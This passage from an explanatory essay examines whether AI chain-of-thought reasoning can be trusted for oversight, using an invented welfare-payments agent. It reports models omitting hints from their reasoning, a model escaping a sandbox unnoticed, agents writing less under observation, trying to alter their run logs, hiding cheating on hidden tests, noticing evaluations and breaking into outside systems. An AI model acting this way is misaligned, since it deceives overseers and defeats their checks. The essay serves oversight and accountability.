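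*DeepFact* (2026) tested accuracy more directly. Specialists with PhD-level knowledge verified claims in AI-written research reports, among which the researchers had hidden some claims whose truth they already knew. Some of these hidden claims had deliberate errors, such as a misattributed citation or a conclusion that went beyond the evidence. The paper concludes that expert verification is unreliable. But verifying a claim in a report differs from following a chain of thought, because the expert may have to find and read the sources.

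None of these studies measured how many errors an expert catches in a long chain of thought in her own field. The welfare office could measure this for its own staff by planting a few known errors in the agent's reasoning, such as a wrong birth date or a misapplied rule, and counting how many the official finds. It would have to remove any planted errors the official missed before anyone acted on the list.

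## Whether the written reasoning is the reasoning that produced the answer

An official who catches every planted error has checked only what the agent wrote, and the agent may have reached its answer some other way. Judges don't have this problem when they decide whether a patent claims a mental process, because the words of the claim define the steps. The problem arises later if the patent owner sues for infringement, because the owner must prove that the defendant's software performs each claimed step. A description in the defendant's brochure is weak evidence if the source code does something else. A chain of thought, like the brochure, is a description that may not match the steps actually performed.

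A chain of thought is faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* requires that the content of a written step be present in the model's activations (the numbers its layers compute) and that it help cause the output. Suppose the welfare agent writes that a woman qualifies for the benefit because of her father's work history. If the agent had actually settled on "qualifies" after seeing her diagnosis, the sentence about her father would be unfaithful, even if it were true and legally sufficient and the official could confirm it.

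### Hints that models don't mention

Nobody can yet read a model's activations well enough to compare them with its text, so researchers usually test faithfulness by changing the question. In the best-known experiments, reported in Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), researchers asked two models multiple-choice questions, once as written and once with a hint added. Some hints were harmless, such as a remark that a professor favored answer A. Others were improper, such as a message telling the model it had gained unauthorized access to the answer.

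If a model answers C without a hint and A with a hint pointing to A, the hint probably caused the change, so a faithful chain of thought should mention it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Anthropic also trained models in settings that rewarded choosing a hinted wrong answer. The models learned to choose that answer almost every time, but in most of the settings their chains of thought hardly ever mentioned the hint.

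A test like this can expose an omission, but it can't establish that a chain of thought is faithful, because it checks only for the one influence the researchers planted. A model that mentions the professor may leave out other things that mattered more. Copying a letter from these hints also takes no reasoning, so the model could use them without writing about them.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, replied later in 2025 that unfaithful reasoning can still be informative. Its researchers tested models with hints that took some working out. For example, a hint might say that the number of the right option is the remainder after dividing 17 × 23 by 4. The product is 391, which leaves 3, so the hint points to the third option. When the hints were hard enough, the models nearly always wrote out the work, and a reader could see that they had used the hints. METR argued that the written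 reasoning is good enough for a developer if it lets a monitor catch the behavior that matters, even if it omits some influences on the answer.

In *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), METR measured how much seeing an agent's reasoning helps monitors catch it attempting a secret side task. Seeing GPT-5's reasoning raised the monitors' catch rate by more than 50 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.5's reasoning helped much less, perhaps because the monitors saw only summaries of it or because they already caught Claude very often without it.

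When the monitors had no reasoning to read, an agent's chance of completing the side task undetected seemed to depend on how capable it was compared with the monitor. So if the welfare agent's reasoning became useless, the office would probably need a stronger monitor, and it might not be able to get one as capable as the agent.

### Faithful reasoning that a monitor can't judge

Faithfulness concerns how a model's written reasoning relates to its computation, while monitorability also depends on what a monitor can do with that reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* uses two case studies to argue that evidence for one doesn't establish the other.

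In the first, the model DeepSeek-14B looked for security flaws in computer code. The researchers found a weighted combination of its activations that correlated with the model identifying a flaw. When they held that combination at its average value, the model's verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for random combinations. A difference this large would arise by chance about one time in twenty, so this is modest evidence that the written step contributed to the answer.

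A jury of three OpenAI models then labeled each analysis correct, partially correct or incorrect, given the code, the reasoning, DeepSeek's answer and the correct answer. The jury's label matched the human label 42% of the time, while labeling every analysis correct would have matched 53% of the time. The researchers repeated the test with analyses from two other models. Across all three sets of analyses, the jury labeled only 4 of the 34 incorrect ones as incorrect.

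One of the jury's mistakes was accepting DeepSeek's analysis of a C program that joins two copies of a text. In C, a null character marks the end of a text. According to the analysis, null characters hidden inside the text would make the program measure it as too short, set aside too little memory and overflow. But the functions that copy the text stop at the same null character as the function that measures it. If the text is "ab", a null and then "cd", the program measures a length of 2, sets aside 2 × 2 + 1 = 5 characters, and copies "abab" and an end marker, which fit exactly. Both human reviewers rejected the analysis.

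The jury had all the information it needed to see the mistake, so more faithful written reasoning would not have helped. A monitor that can't follow a technical argument will misjudge it whether or not the argument reflects the model's real reasoning.

In the second case study, by contrast, the monitor made no mistakes in identifying which answers had changed when a hint appealed to authority, but it could have done as well from the final answers alone. Seven different analyses of the model's activations failed to isolate a compact mechanism behind the change. The mechanism may be spread across many parts of the network. So the monitor succeeded even though nobody had established that the reasoning was faithful.

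The paper proposes that anyone making a claim about oversight should state which property they tested and what material they examined. It distinguishes activations, the raw chain of thought, processed versions such as summaries, and the explanation that a user sees. A summary can leave out hesitation and backtracking, or make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. If the welfare office's supplier provides only summaries, evidence about the raw chain of thought doesn't show what the official can detect.

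The supplier may have a good reason to withhold the raw text. OpenAI hid it from users of its first reasoning model, o1-preview. Pachocki (2026), the company's chief scientist, writes in *An Alien Mind* that the main purpose was to protect the chain of thought from pressure to look acceptable. Keeping the text private may therefore make it more useful to OpenAI's own monitors, but it also prevents a customer's official from reading it.

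### Half an hour without notes

METR's 2025 reply depended on hints that models couldn't use without writing out their reasoning. Models can now do much more without writing it out, and researchers measure this by comparing them with people. A model's 50% time horizon is the time people typically need for tasks that the model gets right half the time. To measure it without a chain of thought, researchers make the model answer immediately.

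*Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)* (Greenblatt, 2025) estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon on math problems without chain of thought at 3.5 minutes, and found that this horizon had been doubling every nine months. Greenblatt had also found that models did substantially better when the prompt repeated the problem. In the older experiment, padding with a row of dots hadn't helped. Newer models can evidently use the extra text, presumably because it lets them do more work in parallel, though it doesn't add any layers.

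Ward, Gould and Woodruff, in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, used a broader set of tasks and found slower growth, with the horizon doubling roughly every year since 2019. They estimated GPT-5.5's horizon at about three minutes. Their median forecast was that the horizon could pass seven minutes by 2028, and they expected it to reach about thirty minutes by the end of the decade.

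OpenAI's Astra seems to have got there in 2026. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports results on the same tasks, along with a separate estimate from the UK AI Security Institute:

| Model | Tasks | 50% time horizon without a chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Mathematics | 3.5 minutes |
| GPT-5.5 | Broad set | About 3 minutes |
| GPT-6 Astra | Broad set | 8 minutes to 1 hour, probably 15 to 40 minutes |
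| GPT-6 Astra | Mathematics | 30 minutes |

An increase from 3 minutes to between 15 and 40 minutes is 2.3 to 3.7 doublings, which would have taken two to four years at the earlier pace.

The range for Astra is wide because the model solves nearly all the tasks, and estimating a 50% horizon requires tasks long enough that it often fails. Even so, Astra clearly did much better on tasks that take several dependent steps, such as puzzles and chains of lookups in which each result determines the next lookup. The necessity argument depends on models having to write down their work on such tasks.

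How long a task takes a person is an imperfect guide to what a model has to write down, because it doesn't distinguish tasks with many separate steps, such as the 60,000 comparisons, from tasks whose steps build on each other. The welfare official might need only ten minutes to decide which of two conflicting work records to believe, but that decision might involve several linked inferences. Astra's results suggest that a current model could sometimes make that decision in one pass and write down only the result.

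### Why better prediction means less writing

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 10, 2026) looks for causes of this growth. It finds that base models, which have learned to predict text but have had no further training, are better at reasoning without a chain of thought when they have lower perplexity, meaning they predict text better. It also finds that some architecture changes help.

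To calculate perplexity, a researcher takes the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next and divides 1 by the geometric mean of those probabilities. Suppose a model gave the next three tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The product of these is 1/64, the cube root of that is 1/4, and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens.

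A likely reason for the link is that people often write down results without showing the steps. To predict the number that follows "The product of 83 and 97 is", a model has to multiply in a single pass. As a model gets better at predicting such text, it also gets better at reasoning without writing out the steps.

In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, posted on December 5, draganover (2026) collected further evidence that models' perplexity and no-CoT time horizons are strongly correlated. draganover asks every leading developer to publish how the two vary together, as OpenAI has done. The correlation doesn't show how much of the gain in time horizons comes from better prediction, since developers often improve several things at once. But lower perplexity has long been a main goal of training, so if it does lengthen no-CoT time horizons, developers can't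 easily avoid that effect.

OpenAI also studied controllability, which is how well a model can shape its chain of thought. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that models did this poorly when asked. The November study finds that reinforcement learning (training by reward) and training on text written by other models can both improve controllability. OpenAI calls its two measures imperfect, but concludes from them that chains of thought will become harder to monitor as models become more intelligent.

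The UK AI Security Institute has reached a similar conclusion from testing models before release. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than the institute expected.

### Running the same layers again

Developers can also fit more reasoning into one forward pass by building looped models like Ouro, which run the same layers more than once. Researchers call this recurrent depth. A 40-layer model that runs its layers three times does 120 layers' worth of sequential computation but stores the parameters of only 40.

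In the cup puzzle, a model that combines swaps in pairs needs six rounds to reduce 64 swaps to one rearrangement. If each round takes five layers, a model with 30 layers can handle 64 swaps without writing anything down. Running those layers twice allows twelve rounds, enough for 4,096 swaps if the model can keep track of them all. The same layers can be reused because every round performs the same operation.

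In early September 2026, the news site The Information reported that Astra used a technique of this kind. Marcus (2026), in *Red Alert*, warned that the technique could make monitoring difficult or impossible. He pointed out that OpenAI itself had said better monitoring might have prevented a recent incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents went beyond their assigned task.

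Other critics worried more about what might follow Astra than about Astra itself. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* describes the fear that OpenAI has started a race toward models with more and more loops. Its guess, based partly on a remark by Pachocki, is that Astra has only three or four. Academic researchers trained a model called Huginn with up to 32 loops and then ran it with 64. But the number of loops in academic models hasn't risen steadily.

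Raschka, who writes about how language models work, was not convinced that looping was the problem. He noted that reusing layers adds computation before the next token, just as ordinary layers do, and doesn't suppress a chain of thought. A model with more loops may need to write less, but so may a larger model without loops. He also thought The Information might have misunderstood the technique or meant a different one.

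Raschka is right that extra depth matters the same to an overseer whether it comes from new layers or repeated ones. Looping is still a particular concern because it lets a developer add depth without making the model larger. A developer can also increase the number of loops after training, as Huginn's researchers did, so a limit an evaluator calculates before release may not hold later.

Pachocki was in an awkward position because, as Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, he had co-written the 2025 position paper by Korbak and colleagues, which asked developers to evaluate and report how well people can monitor their models. Under an EU code of practice, developers file such a report with the EU's AI Office.

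In an essay published on September 6, Pachocki called chain-of-thought monitoring OpenAI's "primary bet" for checking how its models behave in new situations, and wrote that the company's ability to rely on it is "progressively diminishing". One reason he gave is that agents now mix their reasoning with messages to people, tools and other AI systems. OpenAI has to supervise many of those messages, which makes it harder to keep the reasoning free from pressure. He also wrote that models have become better at manipulating their own reasoning, and that better pretraining has made them much more capable without any written reasoning.

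The essay doesn't mention loops. If Pachocki is right about pretraining, giving up looping would slow the decline in monitoring but not stop it. Like his critics, he has warned against a race toward models that nobody can monitor. He considers Astra significantly better aligned than its predecessor, meaning more inclined to do what people would want. But he doesn't think any developer has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

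### What remains of the argument from necessity

Some problems are still too long for any model with a fixed number of layers and loops to solve without writing out steps. In early 2026, a plan that would take a person twenty minutes to work out was probably too long for a model to form this way, but Astra may be able to form one about half the time.

If a model has a 50% chance of getting each part of that length right, and the chances are independent, it would complete a five-part scheme only about 3% of the time. But it can divide the scheme into shorter parts that it gets right more reliably. It would then have to write down some intermediate results, but not necessarily the reasons for them. A reader would see a series of conclusions, each of which might look harmless.

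Checking the father's work history takes the welfare official an afternoon. If that means four hours, it is eight times Astra's estimated horizon of thirty minutes, so the agent probably still has to write down some of the work. The horizon would reach four hours in three years if it kept doubling every year, or in 27 months if it doubled every nine months.

Even at that length, the notes may not contain what the official needs. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* finds cases where monitoring failed even though the model could not have answered without its written reasoning.

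The necessity argument is therefore best tested separately for each model. A developer could report the no-CoT time horizon when it releases a model, preferably with separate results for tasks that need many dependent steps. An overseer would then know roughly which kinds of reasoning she can expect to see. She would need new figures whenever the model changed, since an update could remove reasoning she relied on without making the agent's answers worse.

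### Training models to write more

If models no longer need to write out as much of their reasoning, developers can try to train them to write it out anyway. *Monitorability Is Trainable* describes an extra stage of training that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the model's own output. The training uses mutual information, which measures how much reading one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose a model answers yes and no equally often, so a reader starts with one bit of uncertainty about the answer. The mutual information is one bit if the chain of thought always lets her predict the answer, and zero if it doesn't help her predict it at all.

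This method needs no monitor during training, so the model doesn't learn to fool a particular one. The models it helped included some whose chains of thought had become compressed and others that had learned to evade a monitor. But a chain of thought that only stated the answer would get a perfect score on mutual information alone. Such a text can predict what the agent will do, but it doesn't explain why, which the official often needs to know.

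*Loss of Oversight*, a May 2026 report from the UK AI Security Institute, describes most such training methods as early-stage. Many of the experts consulted for the report thought that, with enough work, these methods could become a central part of oversight as the necessity argument weakens.

### Reading the activations

Developers can also look inside the model. The simplest tool is a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. Real probes use thousands of activations, but suppose there are only three. If the activations are 2, −1 and 4 and the weights are 0.5, 1 and 0.25, the total is 1 − 1 + 1, or 1. A probe that raises an alarm above 0.5 would raise one here. Researchers choose the weights using labeled examples, so to detect skipped records they would need cases where an agent skipped some and cases where it didn't.

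A probe could in principle detect something that the model never wrote down. It also takes little extra compute, because the model has already computed the activations. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists probes as the first layer of the company's internal monitoring, before an AI reviewer and an AI investigator. According to *Loss of Oversight*, linear probes are starting to be used in some production settings, but more advanced ways of reading activations aren't yet mature enough for broad use where safety depends on them.

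Probes don't always add information to the written reasoning. In the study of security flaws, probes detected from the activations whether DeepSeek's reasoning contained a given step, such as tracing how data moved through the program. They scored between 0.84 and 0.98 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but simple classifiers that read only the text did about as well. The researchers recorded the activations while the model reread its reasoning, so the probes may have picked up the words themselves. To find out whether a probe can replace missing text, researchers have to test it on reasoning that the model left out.

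Pachocki hopes to combine the two approaches by training monitors with direct access to a model's activations. *Monitorability Is Trainable* gives some support for combining them, since its extra training made both probes and readers of the chain of thought better at predicting unsafe responses.

An overseer would still have trouble checking a probe's alarm. With enough paper, she could do the multiplication and addition herself, so under the in-principle reading the probe's calculation counts as a mental process. But repeating it wouldn't tell her whether the weights detect dishonesty, carelessness or an unusual writing style. She would have to judge the probe by its record on test cases. If the welfare office rents its agent from a company that keeps the activations private, she can't run a probe herself and would depend on the company to run one and tell her the result.

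## Sorting the steps of one chain of thought, and what follows for monitoring

Staff who can't see a model's activations have to judge its work from what it writes and from what they can look up themselves. Take an invented case. The welfare office is buying twenty hospital beds for patients who live at home, and an agent decides whether to pay the supplier's invoice. The payments officer receives this invented chain of thought, which is much shorter and tidier than a real one:

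1. Clause 7.2 of the contract makes payment due once the office approves a delivery schedule.
2. The five items on the invoice are $31,000, $6,400, $2,300, $1,900 and $3,600, which add up to $45,200.
3. I found no duplicate of this invoice among 40,000 past payments.
4. The supplier clusters with low-risk firms.
5. The email giving the supplier's new bank account is genuine.
6. The attached schedule for the twenty deliveries meets all 60 constraints.
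7. No cheaper schedule exists.
8. I recommend payment.

The constraints are things like the hours when each family is at home and the number of beds a truck can carry.

### How the four views sort the steps

| Step | In-principle reading: is it mental? | Practical reading: is it mental? | Monitoring view: must the agent write it down? | Verification view: is it easier to check than to do? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
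| 1. Quotes the clause | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2. Adds five items | Yes | Yes | No | No, but it is quick to redo |
| 3. Finds no duplicate | Yes | Doubtful | No | No |
| 4. Places the supplier with low-risk firms | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| 5. Judges the email genuine | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| 6. Gives a schedule that meets 60 constraints | Yes | Doubtful | Probably | Yes |
| 7. Says no cheaper schedule exists | Yes | No | Only if it really searched | No, unless it gives a proof |
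| 8. Recommends payment | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Taken literally, the in-principle reading can't sort these steps, because it covers all of them, even the search for a cheaper schedule. If the agent only had to put twenty deliveries in order, there would be about 2.4 quintillion possible orders, and a person who considered one per second would need 77 billion years to get through them all.

The practical reading excludes that search, but it accepts the two steps that should worry the officer most. Anyone can form an opinion about an email, and the USPTO classes sorting vectors into clusters as a mental process in its Example 48, but neither fact helps her find out whether the agent is right. Thieves often pose as a supplier and send this kind of message about a new bank account. By contrast, an examiner might doubt that a mind could practically produce the delivery schedule, but the officer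 can check it one constraint at a time.

Under the monitoring view, the agent had to write down very little of this. A capable model can add five numbers or judge an email in one forward pass, and a database program can compare 40,000 payments without the model writing any of the comparisons out. The agent reported these steps anyway, but it could have left out whatever determined its conclusion, such as an instruction hidden in the email.

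The monitoring view gives the officer one clue that the other views don't. A real search for a cheaper schedule takes many dependent steps, so it should leave either notes or a call to a scheduling program. If she finds neither, the agent probably never searched. The clue is less reliable with newer models like Astra, which can do more reasoning without writing it down.

The verification view comes closest to what the officer needs, but a strict version would exclude the sum, because checking an addition means doing it again. She can do that in half a minute, so a sensible version would also accept steps that are quick to redo. The view also explains why "no duplicate" and "no cheaper schedule" are hard to check. If the agent had reported a duplicate, she could confirm it by opening two records. It reported none, so there is no pair of records she can open to confirm that.

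### A procedure for the payments officer

The office should first decide how much counts as one step, for example one claim with the record that supports it. The agent would then have to say which payments it searched and what it counted as a duplicate. A search by invoice number would miss a copy with a new number, but a search by supplier and amount would find it. For the email, the agent would have to give the sender's address and the account number as well as its verdict.

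The officer then asks whether she could check each step herself in ten minutes, with the contract, the payments database, a telephone and a program that tests schedules. A fraud investigator with an hour might be able to trace where the email came from, so the answer could change if someone else did the checking.

She also needs evidence that the written step affected the agent's answer. This hardly matters for the sum and the schedule, since how the agent reached a total doesn't change whether it is correct. It matters for the email, because the office will rely on the same agent's judgment again next month. A log of the agent's actions can show whether it looked up the sender's address. The office can also rerun the case with one thing changed. Suppose the agent recommends payment in 19 of 20 runs with the original email, and in 18 of 20 with a version sent from an obviously wrong address.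 The address then has little effect on the agent's verdict on the email, even if the agent writes that it does.

These reruns should look like ordinary work, because an agent that suspects a test may be more careful than usual. In 96% of episodes in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on work by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI).

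If the officer can't check a step, or can't tell whether it did the work, the office has several options. It can have a separate program redo the step, ask the agent for a certificate, test the agent's judgment against known outcomes or the outside world, or limit what the agent may do. For this invoice, the choices might be:

| Step | What the officer can do in ten minutes | What else the office requires |
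|---|---|---|
| Contract clause | Read it, along with the clauses around it | Nothing |
| Sum | Add the items again | Nothing |
| No duplicate | Search the database herself by supplier and amount | A rerun by a separate program |
| Low-risk cluster | Nothing useful | A test on past suppliers |
| Email | Phone the supplier on the number in the contract | No payment until someone answers |
| Schedule | Run the program that tests schedules | Nothing |
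| No cheaper schedule | Compare the cost with a lower limit | A certificate, if enough money is at stake |
| Recommendation | Nothing beyond the checks above | A narrower permission |

The phone call replaces the agent's reasoning about the email with better evidence, without checking that reasoning. This is often the most practical way to deal with a judgment.

The officer can't tell how reliable the "low-risk" label is by looking at the cluster, so the cluster needs a test. Suppose the office has records of 200 past suppliers, ten of them fraudulent, and the agent places four of those ten among the low-risk firms. It has missed 40% of the frauds, but with only ten cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 74%. Until the office has better figures, the officer should ignore the cluster.

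For the schedule, even a partial certificate is useful. If a truck carries four beds and costs $600 a day, delivering twenty beds takes at least five truck-days, or $3,000. The invoice charges $3,600 for delivery, so the office is overpaying by at most $600, and possibly by nothing, since the families' hours may require a sixth day. She can reasonably stop checking at that point.

The recommendation depends on everything before it, so checking it separately would add little. But the office can control the action that follows. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) makes the general point that an agent with more access and higher stakes can do more harm if it acts wrongly. The office could let the agent pay accounts that staff have already confirmed, and require a person's approval for any new account. A mistake about the email would then delay a payment instead of sending $45,200 to a thief.

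### When in doubt, treat the step as unchecked

When the officer isn't sure whether she can check a step, the office should count it as not checkable. She may be unsure because the email comes with a plausible explanation, and reading that explanation may feel like checking the step.

The reason is that one possible mistake costs far more than the other. Suppose the phone call, including time waiting for an answer, costs $40 of staff time. Calling about a genuine email wastes that $40, while failing to call about a fake one may lose the office $45,200. Assuming the call would settle the matter, it is worth making if the chance of a fake is greater than 40 divided by 45,200, or about 1 in 1,130. Under the patent examiners' more-likely-than-not standard, she would skip the call even if she thought there was a 40% chance of fraud.

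One of the two mistakes is also easier for the office to discover. If the officer wrongly treats a step as uncheckable, she runs a test, finds nothing wrong and can relax the rule next time. But when she wrongly treats a step as checkable, the file shows that a person checked it, so nobody has a reason to look again until the supplier asks about the missing payment.

If the office followed this default and ran a $40 test on every doubtful step of every $60 invoice, it would spend more than it saved unless about two-thirds of those invoices were bad. So it can sensibly pay small invoices with some steps unchecked, but it should record which steps those are, so that managers know how much they are taking on trust and auditors know where to look.

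### Where to spend a person's time

If the officer spent an hour reading the agent's full reasoning, most of that hour would go to steps that software can check better, such as the sum, or to claims that reading can't settle. Her time is best spent where she can get evidence the agent doesn't have and the result could change the decision. For example, one phone call protects $45,200, while a day spent looking for a cheaper schedule would save at most $600.

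She also has to check things the agent didn't mention in its chain of thought, such as whether the office ordered twenty beds or whether the law requires a second signature. A short list of questions to answer about every payment, written before the agent starts, would help her notice such gaps.

### What a monitor's approval doesn't show

The monitor that reads the agent's work before the officer does would typically be another advanced AI agent, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). If the monitor raises no alarm about the invoice, it has found nothing suspicious in the material it received. It hasn't phoned the supplier, and it can't check whether the agent searched all 40,000 payments without access to the database.

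How much a lack of alarms from a monitor tells us also depends on the agent. In one AISI experiment, models tried to break out of a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach, while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest simulated sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, according to 凤凰网. Earlier models had stayed below 15%. The model refused to try in 64% of episodes, which the 45% figure excludes, so it escaped unnoticed in roughly 16% of all episodes. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. The result shows that monitors limited to actions can miss escapes, but not how often a released model would attempt one.

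Monitors that read the reasoning can miss what a model leaves out of it. AISI also told models to leave certain content out of their written reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones but still struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. AISI doesn't know how often models do this without instructions. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less when researchers told them a monitor was watching, so an office that warns its agent about the monitor may have less to read.

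OpenAI has also reported that its agents tried to alter records of their own runs. Their reasoning stayed readable in those cases, and METR found no evidence that any agent had successfully tampered with it. Still, the welfare office should store the log where the agent can't edit it, because the log is the officer's main evidence that the database search took place.

OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* finds that a weak monitor watches a strong agent better when it has more computing power for reasoning, and that the improvement is larger when it can read the agent's chain of thought. The office could therefore pay for longer monitoring of large invoices, as long as the monitor can read the agent's reasoning.

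For some decisions, a fixed rule works better than a monitor's judgment. In *Behavior Cue Reasoning*, Cui, Killian and Ammanabrolu (2026) trained two small models to write a marker and then their current best answer whenever that answer changed. In one test, a game with hazards such as water and lava, each marked answer was a move the model was considering. Language models acting as monitors struggled to recognize unsafe moves, but a program that compared each move with a set of rules classified them almost perfectly. In 80% of the cases where the model's final proposal would have been unsafe, the program could recover a safe move from the model's earlier reasoning. The success rate rose from 46% to 96%.

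Few offices have rules as clear as a game's, but the payments office has at least one, which is that no money should go to an account that nobody has confirmed by phone. A program can enforce that rule without determining whether the email is genuine.

### Raw reasoning or a summary

The officer needs to know whether she is reading the agent's raw chain of thought or a summary of it. A summary might shorten "The sender's address has an extra letter, but that is probably a typo" to "Checked the sender's address." This is accurate, but it leaves out the extra letter, the only fact that would have made her suspicious.

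The monitor and the officer may also read different texts. If the company that supplies the agent runs its monitor on the raw reasoning but gives the office only summaries, the officer can't judge the monitor's performance from what she reads. The office should ask the company which text the monitor reads, and whether the published results come from tests on that same text.

A contract could respect the company's reasons for keeping raw reasoning private and still require it to store the text for a fixed period, say two years. It could also require the company to let an independent investigator read a random sample and everything connected with a disputed payment. Without the sample, the office has almost no way to tell whether the summaries leave out important facts.

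An office can't count on the law to make developers keep this evidence. *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) points out that US state AI laws require developers to report safety incidents but don't specify what evidence they must keep. A company could report an incident on time after deleting the reasoning that would explain it.

### Training models to be easier to monitor

Access to raw reasoning is less useful if the reasoning becomes less informative, as it did with Astra. OpenAI calls monitorability "a core pillar" of its safety cases, which are its arguments that a system is safe enough. Tomek Korbak, the lead author of the 2025 position paper, wrote while working at OpenAI that chain-of-thought monitoring "has no good substitute now", The Stack reported.

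Some researchers are trying to reverse the decline through training. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, from October 2026, the model makes several attempts at the same task, each with its own chain of thought and output. The researchers calculate how likely each output would be after each of the chains. Suppose one attempt ends in "pay". That answer has a probability of 0.8 after its own chain, and 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2 after the chains from three other attempts. The average over all four is 0.4, so the answer is twice as likely after its own chain as it is on average. The reward is the logarithm of that ratio (one bit here) divided by the length of the output. Training concentrates on the least informative chains, because a monitor is most likely to fail on those.

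A model could earn this reward by inventing a code that guided its behavior but that readers couldn't understand. The method discourages this by penalizing the model for changing which outputs follow from a given chain of thought.

One experiment started with a small model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks and hide the cheating from a monitor. The model passed the tests it could see and usually failed the hidden ones.

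| | Before the extra training | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Programs that cheat | 86.3% | 26.6% |
| Programs that pass the hidden tests | 11.2% | 48.6% |
| Cheating programs the monitor catches | 1.4% | 37.4% |
| Other programs it wrongly flags | 2.9% | 3.9% |

Cheating that escaped the monitor fell from about 85% of all programs to about 17%, mostly because the model cheated less often. The monitor still missed more than half of the remaining cheating. Rewarding chains of thought only for being longer worked much less well. When they were about the same length, the monitor caught only 3.9% of the cheating.

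The gains aren't explained by copying the answer into the chain of thought, though the reward would permit it. When the researchers removed the copied answers, the monitor's results hardly changed.

It is unclear whether the improvement would last through further training or hold up against a model that adapts to evade monitoring. The method also takes a lot of computation for agents that take many actions, such as the payments agent, because the researchers have to generate and score alternative continuations.

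*Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) tries three other training methods, one of which directly rewards the model according to how well a monitor does. All three can improve monitorability, but the paper's two ways of scoring it sometimes give different conclusions for the same task. A company that advertises a more monitorable model should therefore say how it measured the improvement.

Another kind of training grades a model's steps. This can produce sounder reasoning, which would help the officer check the contract clause or the schedule. But the Frontier Model Forum warns that it may require training the chain of thought itself, which could make that text less reliable as evidence of misconduct. The Forum leaves open the possibility that grading steps is still the right choice. That seems plausible for work where the officer can check every result, but it is harder to defend for an agent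 that can move money in response to an email.

### What governments ask developers to report

AISI's May 2026 report, *Loss of Oversight*, drew on interviews with 25 experts and identified more than twenty ways oversight could get worse. It describes the chain of thought as currently the most informative signal for monitoring. Watching actions alone provides a minimum level of oversight, and works best when a harmful action is obviously incriminating. A payment to a thief isn't, because it looks the same in the log as a payment to a supplier.

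In December, Taylor and colleagues published tests that follow up on that report by tracking the same properties in new models before release. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when misbehavior is hard to hide or requires long reasoning, but it sees no sign that the decline will reverse by itself. Google DeepMind has acknowledged that Gemini 4 Argon is less monitorable than earlier versions.

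AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026) offers to work with companies on shared practices that could later inform formal standards, but AISI has no plan to make developers follow particular rules. The EU's approach is more formal. Under its code of practice, the AI Office receives the monitorability reports that Constantin describes and can compare one model with the next. A welfare office buying an agent would still have to ask the company for the results, preferably on tasks like the office's own.

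Reports also depend on the company's cooperation. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviews twenty ways to govern AI systems in use, including chain-of-thought monitorability. A second rater was more cautious than Ansari about how ready it is. Ansari concludes that none of the twenty would be adequate against a highly capable state that was running a model and wanted to evade the rules. An ordinary software company is a much easier case, but the office still relies on it to say truthfully which model it runs and which text the monitor reads.

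In *Suspicious Minds*, published in *Lawfare*, O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue that AI that nobody can monitor undermines accountability, and that developers shouldn't make their systems more capable in ways that make them harder to scrutinize. They begin with the incidents of summer 2026, when AI agents from several companies broke into outside computer systems, including Hugging Face's.

Accountability matters in much smaller cases too. If the $45,200 goes to a thief, an auditor will ask who decided that the email was genuine and on what evidence. The auditor could learn this from a record of the phone call, and the raw reasoning might show why the agent believed the email. If the file contains only a summary and a monitor's approval, the officer will have signed for a decision she can't explain.
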